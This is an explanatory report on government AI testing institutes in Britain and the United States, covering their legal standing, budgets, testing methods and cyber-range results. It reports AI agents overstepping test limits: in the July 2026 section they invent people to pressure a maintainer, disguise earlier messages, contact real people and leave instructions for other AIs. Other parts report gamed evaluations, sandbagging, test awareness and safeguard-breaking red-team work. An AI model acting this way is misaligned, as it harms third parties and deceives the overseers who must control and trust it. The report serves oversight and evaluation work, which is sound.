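# Government bodies that test AI for safety before binding law exists

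## What these bodies are and what they can do without a law

An AI safety institute is a government unit that tests advanced AI models, works on better ways of testing them, and advises ministers on the risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea announced theirs within about a year, and Australia followed in November 2025. Most of these units began work when no law in their country required AI developers to show them anything. They relied on developers agreeing to give them access to models, and developers can withdraw that access.

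### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the list of frontier models keeps changing. There is no settled definition of where the frontier begins. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, acknowledges this and refers to "the cutting edge" of the technology. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group largely from Beijing research institutions, also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training computation. Such a definition is workable for a body that chooses which models to test and then asks for them, but a law has to let companies know beforehand whether its duties apply to them. The European Union's AI Act uses a numerical threshold, which *The AI Safety Institute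 International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives as 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the calculations used to train a model.

An evaluation body is a government unit that tests AI models and advises on their risks, with or without legal powers. A regulator is a public authority that can order a company to do something and penalise it for refusing. Binding law means legislation that requires AI developers to do something and penalises them if they don't, so it excludes voluntary codes and companies' summit pledges. A body has a statutory footing when an act of parliament or Congress provides for its existence, tasks or powers.

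A law can establish a testing body without giving it power over companies. American companies asked for roughly that in 2024. In October, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging Congress to authorise the US institute in law, and an earlier letter from AI companies, in July, argued that a statute would give experts a venue to contribute to "voluntary standards", as CSIS recounts. Such a statute would have made the institute harder for a president to close, but it would not have required companies to give the institute their models. The EU's AI Office has a legal basis in the AI Act and, according to a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, can request information from model providers and apply sanctions. The UK institute has no statutory basis and no power to compel companies.

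### From a British taskforce to an international network

The first of these bodies began in April 2023, when the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, with the taskforce's researchers as its first staff. The launch coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park, where governments signed a declaration on the risks of models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. They named deliberate misuse and loss of human control as the main dangers, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed to a shared scientific report on AI risks, which the UK commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a panel of experts.

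The United States announced its institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) treat these three as a single type: governmental, technical, focused on the safety of advanced models, and without regulatory powers. They classify the EU AI Office, which opened in early 2024, separately because it also enforces a law.

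At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to make their institutes' work fit together. CSIS pointed out that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and said only that cooperation "may include" activities such as coordinating research and exchanging tests. On 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed. The members chose four priorities: research, common practice in testing, shared guidance on how to read test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They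 qualified the sharing of results with "as appropriate". Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would have an institute.

In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government explained the change by citing evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The British and American institutes had by then dropped "safety" from their names. The network has since met again in Seoul, and its members run joint tests. It has also issued a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

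### Five tasks

CSIS identified nine functions in the public statements of the network's members. Most members concentrate on seven. The other two are investigating breaches of domestic rules, which only the EU does, and encouraging domestic innovation, which is not a main job for most members. The seven common functions overlap a good deal, and with one addition they can be grouped into five tasks.

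- **Testing models.** Testers try to find out whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, whether it can act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests) hold up under attack. Testing before release, or pre-deployment testing, is worth the most, since a developer can still fix what testers find. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues could find significant published work on concrete tests from only one of the three first institutes, the British one.
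- **Research on testing methods.** The field is young, and UK government planners worried from the start that evaluators would underestimate what a system can do. The UK institute released a testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Singapore has a comparable toolkit, Project Moonshot. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' work.
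- **Guidance and standards.** The US institute's first draft guidance, in July 2024, dealt with the misuse of powerful models: how a developer might set risk thresholds, for example, and how it might protect a model from theft. Guidance of this kind has no force until a company, a standards organisation or a legislature takes it up.
- **Advice to ministers and regulators.** This is the addition; CSIS does not count it separately. The British founding paper has the institute passing what it learns to policymakers and regulators, and at the expert workshop that Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, summarised, coordination with regulatory bodies came up as a job in its own right.
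- **Exchange with foreign counterparts.** Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on this in April 2024. That June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and that the results had gone to the US institute too. Companies are wary of this, because every extra government with sensitive details of a model is one more place from which they could leak.

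Each country decides how much weight to give each task. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that the members agreed on a purpose in Seoul and left each country to interpret it. Resources also differ. In late 2024, CSIS found annual budgets clustering around $10 million and staffs of 20 to 30 at the more established institutes, with Britain's budget far larger at about £50 million.

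### What an institute has in place of a statute

These bodies usually begin with a decision by the executive. The British government created its institute through a policy paper that the technology secretary presented to Parliament, not through an act. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Secretary tasks on AI standards, and the new institute became part of that department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A later minister or president can rename, redirect or close such a body without asking the legislature. The Labour government renamed the British one the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Observers disagree about whether its remit grew or shrank, and there is no act defining the remit to check. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which dates the change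 to January, describes a broader mandate that adds AI-enabled cyber threats to the original work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a narrowing towards national security that pushed civil society's concerns out of scope.

In 2023, British ministers promised to keep the British institute's funding at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed that much. A later government can decide that it has not shown this. In the United States, Congress controls the amount. For fiscal year 2025, the Biden administration requested an extra $47.7 million for the US institute and related work on AI research, standards and testing. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, the same as in 2024–25 and about an eighth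 of what its British counterpart gets.

These bodies get access to models through agreements with companies. The British prime minister announced in 2023 that leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, but the institute's founding paper said only that the government would "seek" the same for the institute. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stresses that a company can withdraw access at any time. Journalists reported as early as April 2024 that some developers were not giving the British testers the access they had promised, which the institute denied. A developer's home government can also ask it to withhold a model, as the United States has done over British testers' access.

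Araujo and colleagues think companies cooperate partly because the institute is a government body, and a company that refuses a polite request risks stronger enforcement later. That seems right, but the legislature would have to authorize that enforcement, so the threat presumably weakens if years go by and no bill appears.

The first two institutes both hired well-known researchers. The American one hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety check. Staff with that background can judge a developer's claims and design tests that the developer has not thought of. They can also resign, and the companies they test are obvious places for them to work next. Their political superiors can also dismiss or transfer them. The US centre's director lost his job within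 days of getting it in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Because the centre is so small, losing three senior people would remove a large share of its expertise.

Classified information is the one asset that private testers cannot easily match. A developer cannot check its model's answers about weapons against classified knowledge it is not allowed to see. The UK government argued in 2023 that this is why only governments can test models on national security questions, and it gave the institute help from the defence and intelligence community. The agencies that own the secrets decide how much to share with the testers, and if an agency stops sharing, the institute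 has little that a good outside laboratory lacks.

Finally, an institute can publish its findings. CSIS compares the institutes with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. The comparison is somewhat generous to the AI institutes, because the highway agency also sets national safety standards, as the AP notes, and so does not rely on ratings alone. The British institute also said at the outset that it would not designate any system as "safe", which rules out anything like a star rating. A government can easily stop its institute from publishing, and a company can limit what the institute publishes by insisting on trade secrets. The US centre stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members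 of Congress began asking why.

### What it cannot do

Without a law, a testing body cannot require a developer to hand over a model. If the developer refuses, the testers have to wait for the public release and test that. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds no mechanism in Britain for reporting a refusal to Parliament or the public, so outsiders have no reliable count of how often developers refuse.

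Without a law, a testing body cannot require an incident report. The British founding paper suggested one process for the public to report harms from AI systems and another for companies to disclose information to the bodies responsible for public safety. In April 2026 Britain still had no effective system for reporting AI incidents, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. The World Internet Conference looked at public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, a testing body knows what a model did in the laboratory but has to rely on the press or the developer's goodwill to learn what it did elsewhere.

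It cannot delay a release either. The UK government wrote that its institute would hold no responsibility for release decisions and that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test. If a team finds a serious flaw the day before a launch, it can tell the company and ministers, but the company decides whether to release. The institute also cannot fine a company for refusing access, withdrawing it halfway through a test, or ignoring the result.

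Araujo and colleagues see advantages in an institute that has no power to punish companies. It can stay small and quick, avoid the procedures that such power requires, and keep out of political fights. They suggest it is also better placed to work with developers. But they acknowledge that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write sounder rules, and that critics fear a comfortable voluntary relationship will weaken support for regulation. Their case for separating expertise from enforcement also depends on some other agency having the powers. Where no regulator for frontier models exists, the institute can warn ministers, but they may have no legal power to issue an order in response.

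## United Kingdom: how the AI Security Institute tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more money than any other government unit that tests AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of what it might do to computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States given access to test it, according to a New York Times feature republished by The Indian Express. The results it has published since then are among the most detailed public evidence on how well frontier models can carry out a cyberattack. In summer 2026 one of the institute's tests went wrong when AI agents (models that use tools and work towards a goal over many steps on their own) targeted real people on the open internet.

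### Place in government, staff and money

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided the department's functions among other ministries. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with AI strategy and responsibility for AI adoption in the civil service. The reorganisation also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to run overall strategy. The move brings the testers closer to the prime minister, but it also puts them in the same department as the officials who promote AI in public services. In October the institute's website still listed it under the old department.

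Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of September, for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined.

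When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. A year later the institute had over 30 technical researchers, by AISI's count, and by 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many of the staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

Published budget figures range from £66 million to £360 million because they count different things. A Bloomberg column republished by Mint gives an annual budget of £66 million and a 2025 government award of £240 million, which would last just over three and a half years at that rate. The New York Times figure of £360 million covers all government backing and appears to be the total committed since the institute began. The annual figure is the one to compare with the American centre's $10 million.

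Staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would be useful to someone who wanted one. The institute's researchers also do not learn how the companies trained the models they test.

### What the new name left out

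Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the change of name in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of his department would deal with. He gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and told it to test models from any country, open or closed.

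Kyle presented this as no real change because the team had "always focussed on" these priorities, which is only partly right. The UK government had put both safety and security in scope in 2023, and the early plan in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* included a workstream on AI's effects on individuals and society, under the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield.

Some of that social research continued under the new name. AISI's publications include a study of chatbots and voters in September 2025, one on political persuasion in the journal *Science* that December, and one in April 2026 on models' tendency to flatter their users. The institute also continued research on models that act against their operators' wishes. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects on alignment, the problem of getting models to do reliably what people intend, from a £27 million fund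 it runs with partners. The remit narrowed mainly by leaving out bias and free speech. It still covered loss of control, and Kyle's statement mentioned risks that come "from the models themselves".

### One evaluation from start to finish

The institute first gets access to a model through a voluntary agreement with its developer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given the institute early access to their recent core models, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The agreements also allow the institute to have a developer's classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, switched off for cyber tests. With them on, the tests would measure the filters as much as the model. The institute needs no agreement to test open-weight models, which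 anyone can download.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses which models to test and which dangers to test for. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated in its first year on models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems of the day. Its main areas are now cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, AI's influence on people, and how models behave when their instructions conflict with their goals.

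In 2024 a common quick method of testing a model was to ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. This measures knowledge, but is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out an attack. To test cyber skills, the institute moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to work its way through. Its staff compare tasks by estimating how long each would take a skilled person.

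The institute tests an agent by putting it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and giving it a goal and a set of tools. It repeats each test several times because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. Each run has a limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In the April evaluation of Mythos Preview, the limit was 50 million tokens for the harder capture-the-flag challenges and 100 million for the cyber ranges. Staff then go through the transcripts, partly with software, to see how the agent got its result. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models had reached good scores in ways the designers did not intend.

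When the institute tests safeguards, it leaves the filters on and its red team tries to get past them. New York Times reporters watched four members of the team work on a chatbot that at first refused to help with a biological weapon, but eventually complied after a program sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. By January 2026 the institute had results from 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, which it did not name, and had broken the safeguards of every one, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 tries. Most attempts failed, but someone who can automate them does not need a high success rate. The red team has also begun attacking the monitoring systems that developers use inside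 their own companies.

After that, the institute reports privately to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

The institute publishes its findings last, if at all. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is fast for a government body. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations of named models up to January 2026, and the institute has published several more since, most of them about cyberattacks. Someone who relied on its published work would probably overestimate how much time it spends on hacking and underestimate how much it spends on biology.

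### Inspect

In spring 2024 the institute released Inspect, a testing framework that handles the parts most evaluations have in common. An evaluator writes the prompts, decides which tools the model may use, and lets the exchange run over many turns. The software can then have a second model grade the answers, which greatly reduces how much people have to read but adds the grader's own mistakes. The institute has published a statistical method for checking how reliable these graders are.

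The institute has steadily added to the software. It released dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for building sandboxes in 2025. In 2026 it published a method for searching transcripts, along with a companion tool, Inspect Scout. Another tool repeats a test only until the estimate is precise enough. This reduces costs, since a single run on a cyber range can use 100 million tokens.

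Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. They would like it to become the industry's standard tool. Shared software makes it easier for one country to repeat another's test, but the results may not be comparable because the token budget, the number of runs and the instructions to the model can still differ.

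### Attacks on simulated networks

The institute's test range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges; no model could solve any of them before April 2025. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. The institute warned against reading much into that failure because the model got stuck in the office-network part and never reached the industrial equipment.

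In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model. That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Ten runs of each version are too few to establish that the model improved at all, even though its successes rose from three to six. Under the 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for small counts of successes, 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and 6 out of 10 with about 31% to 83%. Those ranges overlap a lot. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty runs were going to succeed anyway, chance would split the nine at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The institute would need around 40 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 30%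 to 60%.

The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, although it is also only 3 out of 10. No model had finished that range before, and one completed run is enough to show that a model can. Together, the two results suggest that the newer version was probably better, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

The institute also tracks how the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own changes over time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. It was unclear whether their results marked a new trend or a single jump.

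Both ranges lacked the defences of a well-run company. Nobody was watching for intruders, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute said in April that it would need harder ranges, and it spent five months building one, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with three separately administered networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The institute expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

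On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the research network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because the results were so one-sided, a dozen runs is enough to show a high success rate on this range.

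| Model | Range | Runs completed | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

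The intervals cover only random variation between runs, not faults in the range such as the one in Zero Energy. According to the institute, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended, though still no login details. In effect, the models began inside a network that had already been breached. The range also had no security staff to respond, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and the simulated company had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team.

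### The tests of 25–28 July 2026

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They declared a security incident and shut down every run within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

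The evaluation compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a project's maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and left instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

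The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time and was meant to let agents download tools as a human attacker would. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions also implied that the task could not be solved within its limits. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents did the same in runs where they had everything they needed.

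Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so again because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An interval like those in the table above would therefore be meaningless here.

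Narayan, the minister, told The Indian Express that the institute had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly. The institute did stop it quickly after the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had nothing in place to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute admitted that it had not revisited its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that in several cases only human vigilance had made the difference between failure and success.

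The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to tighten control of internet access, watch evaluations in real time, and design them on the assumption that an agent may try to exceed its instructions. By 1 October it had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and was resuming most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The later Zero Energy runs took place without internet access. The institute also said it would audit past evaluations for behaviour it had missed, and that it intended to have METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

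The institute then tested whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave the same way, this time in a simulation. It ran the test before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When the testers rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally. It often asked for permission first, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

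The institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation of this test, because a model that has noticed it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. An inquiry into the July incident gives some reason not to rely heavily on that explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the original task in simulated copies and studied the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for reasons that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

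### How far the results can be trusted

A successful test is the strongest evidence an evaluation can give, because it shows that the model can do the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. It is much less certain how far the ability carries over to a different setting. The institute kept within this limit in its claims about Mythos Preview. It said that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

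A failed test proves much less than a passed one. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. The institute has since found that raising such limits also changes how fast the whole field appears to be advancing. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the institute has run exercises to test how well ten methods detect it. This is awkward for a government that wants to know whether a model is safe to release, because tests of this kind are worst at establishing that a model cannot do something dangerous.

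Models can also learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide the surroundings. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, a clean result could mislead the testers, and they might have no way to tell.

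The opposite objection is that impressive scores are a poor guide to harm in the world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. I think this is a fair warning against treating a solved cyber range as a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore the results. The institute runs its cyber ranges with the developers' filters off, while the public versions of the models have them on. An attacker also has to get into a network and avoid whoever is monitoring it. The absence of a catastrophe might mean that the models are less capable than they look or that these other barriers have held so far, and the institute's figures are not enough to tell which.

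### Whether developers act on the findings, and what gets published

The evidence that developers fix what the institute finds is encouraging but thin, and most of it comes from people with an interest in the answer. Davies says that developers do fix the flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, citing the annual report of the department that ran the institute. Neither account lets an outsider check how serious the flaws were or how many the developer repaired before launch. Developers' cooperation has not so far produced a model that the institute's red team could not break. The repairs may still be real, since a fix for one attack may do nothing against the next.

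Anthropic responded more visibly to the July incident, publishing its own inquiry into Mythos 5 on 23 October, the same day as the institute's. With GPT-6 Astra, the public can see the finding but not what OpenAI did about it. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour, and said that sandboxing and monitoring might also be necessary.

The institute tests models with the developers' consent, which gives it a reason to be tactful with them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the companies' goodwill less certain since the White House asked the companies in September to hold new models back from British testers. There is some evidence that tact affects what the institute publishes. It has mostly published its results on broken safeguards without naming the models, so customers cannot use them to choose a safer product, and companies with weak safeguards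 avoid public embarrassment. But anonymity also keeps attackers from learning which product to try, so tact may not be the reason for it.

Between August and October 2026, the institute published damaging findings that named Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, even though it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their next models. It would probably not have done so if the companies could veto its reports in practice. But outsiders cannot compare what it published with what it withheld, so they cannot tell whether the companies kept other findings from being published.

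The institute replied in a September letter that it was in daily conversation with its industry partners and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The institute also acknowledged in the letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, Narayan was confident that testing of the latest models would continue, but he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

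In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It wants to work out good practice with them, some of which could later become formal technical standards. Others are calling for AISI to have the power to impose requirements.

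## United States: a testing centre whose role each administration rewrites

The American centre has had three names since 2023, and presidents and commerce secretaries have changed its purpose. They didn't need a vote in Congress because no act of Congress sets out the centre's tasks. The centre tests models from most of the leading American developers. In 2026 the White House began to influence which models those developers could release and to whom, but the centre had only a small part in those decisions.

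### From the 2023 order to the first agreements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department the work on standards and testing that the new institute took over. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry, to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. The requirement applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers did not have to hand over a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement. The institute continued as a unit of the standards agency, NIST.

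Under the August 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic would each give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute, together with its British counterpart, would suggest safety improvements to the companies. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

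### The renaming of June 2025 and the Action Plan

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's new task list, reprinted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The department also told the centre to compare American AI with that of adversaries, to look for backdoors and foreign influence in foreign models, and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

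The list does not mention loss of control, which governments at Bletchley had named as one of the main dangers. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", which is reasonable if it means that claims need evidence, but less so if it excludes dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet, since finding those is one purpose of testing.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed the centre's role in testing frontier models for national security risks. It also called for evaluations of Chinese models, including how closely their answers followed the Communist Party's positions. One of the plan's recommendations led to changes in the centre's industry consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that had published little about its work. NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026 and widened its remit, according to FedScoop's *NIST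 AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Some safety work continued, with two of the six task groups dealing with AI risks and with chemical and biological security.

In slides presented in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Three were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad and tracking competition with China. The other two were deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

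### What the agreements of May 2026 provide

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release and continue testing and research afterwards.

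Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason they switch off filters for the British institute's cyber tests. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. Under the June 2025 task list, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably run the classified ones. Officials from those agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

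NIST said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The count covers work both before and after release. It does not show how many models were checked before launch, how many flaws the testers found, or whether developers fixed them.

Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The testing seems to have continued, since two sources told Transformer in July that the centre was working on frontier models as it always had.

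### One published evaluation: DeepSeek

The centre's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, is a good example of its public reporting. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks that covered skill, cost, security and political slant.

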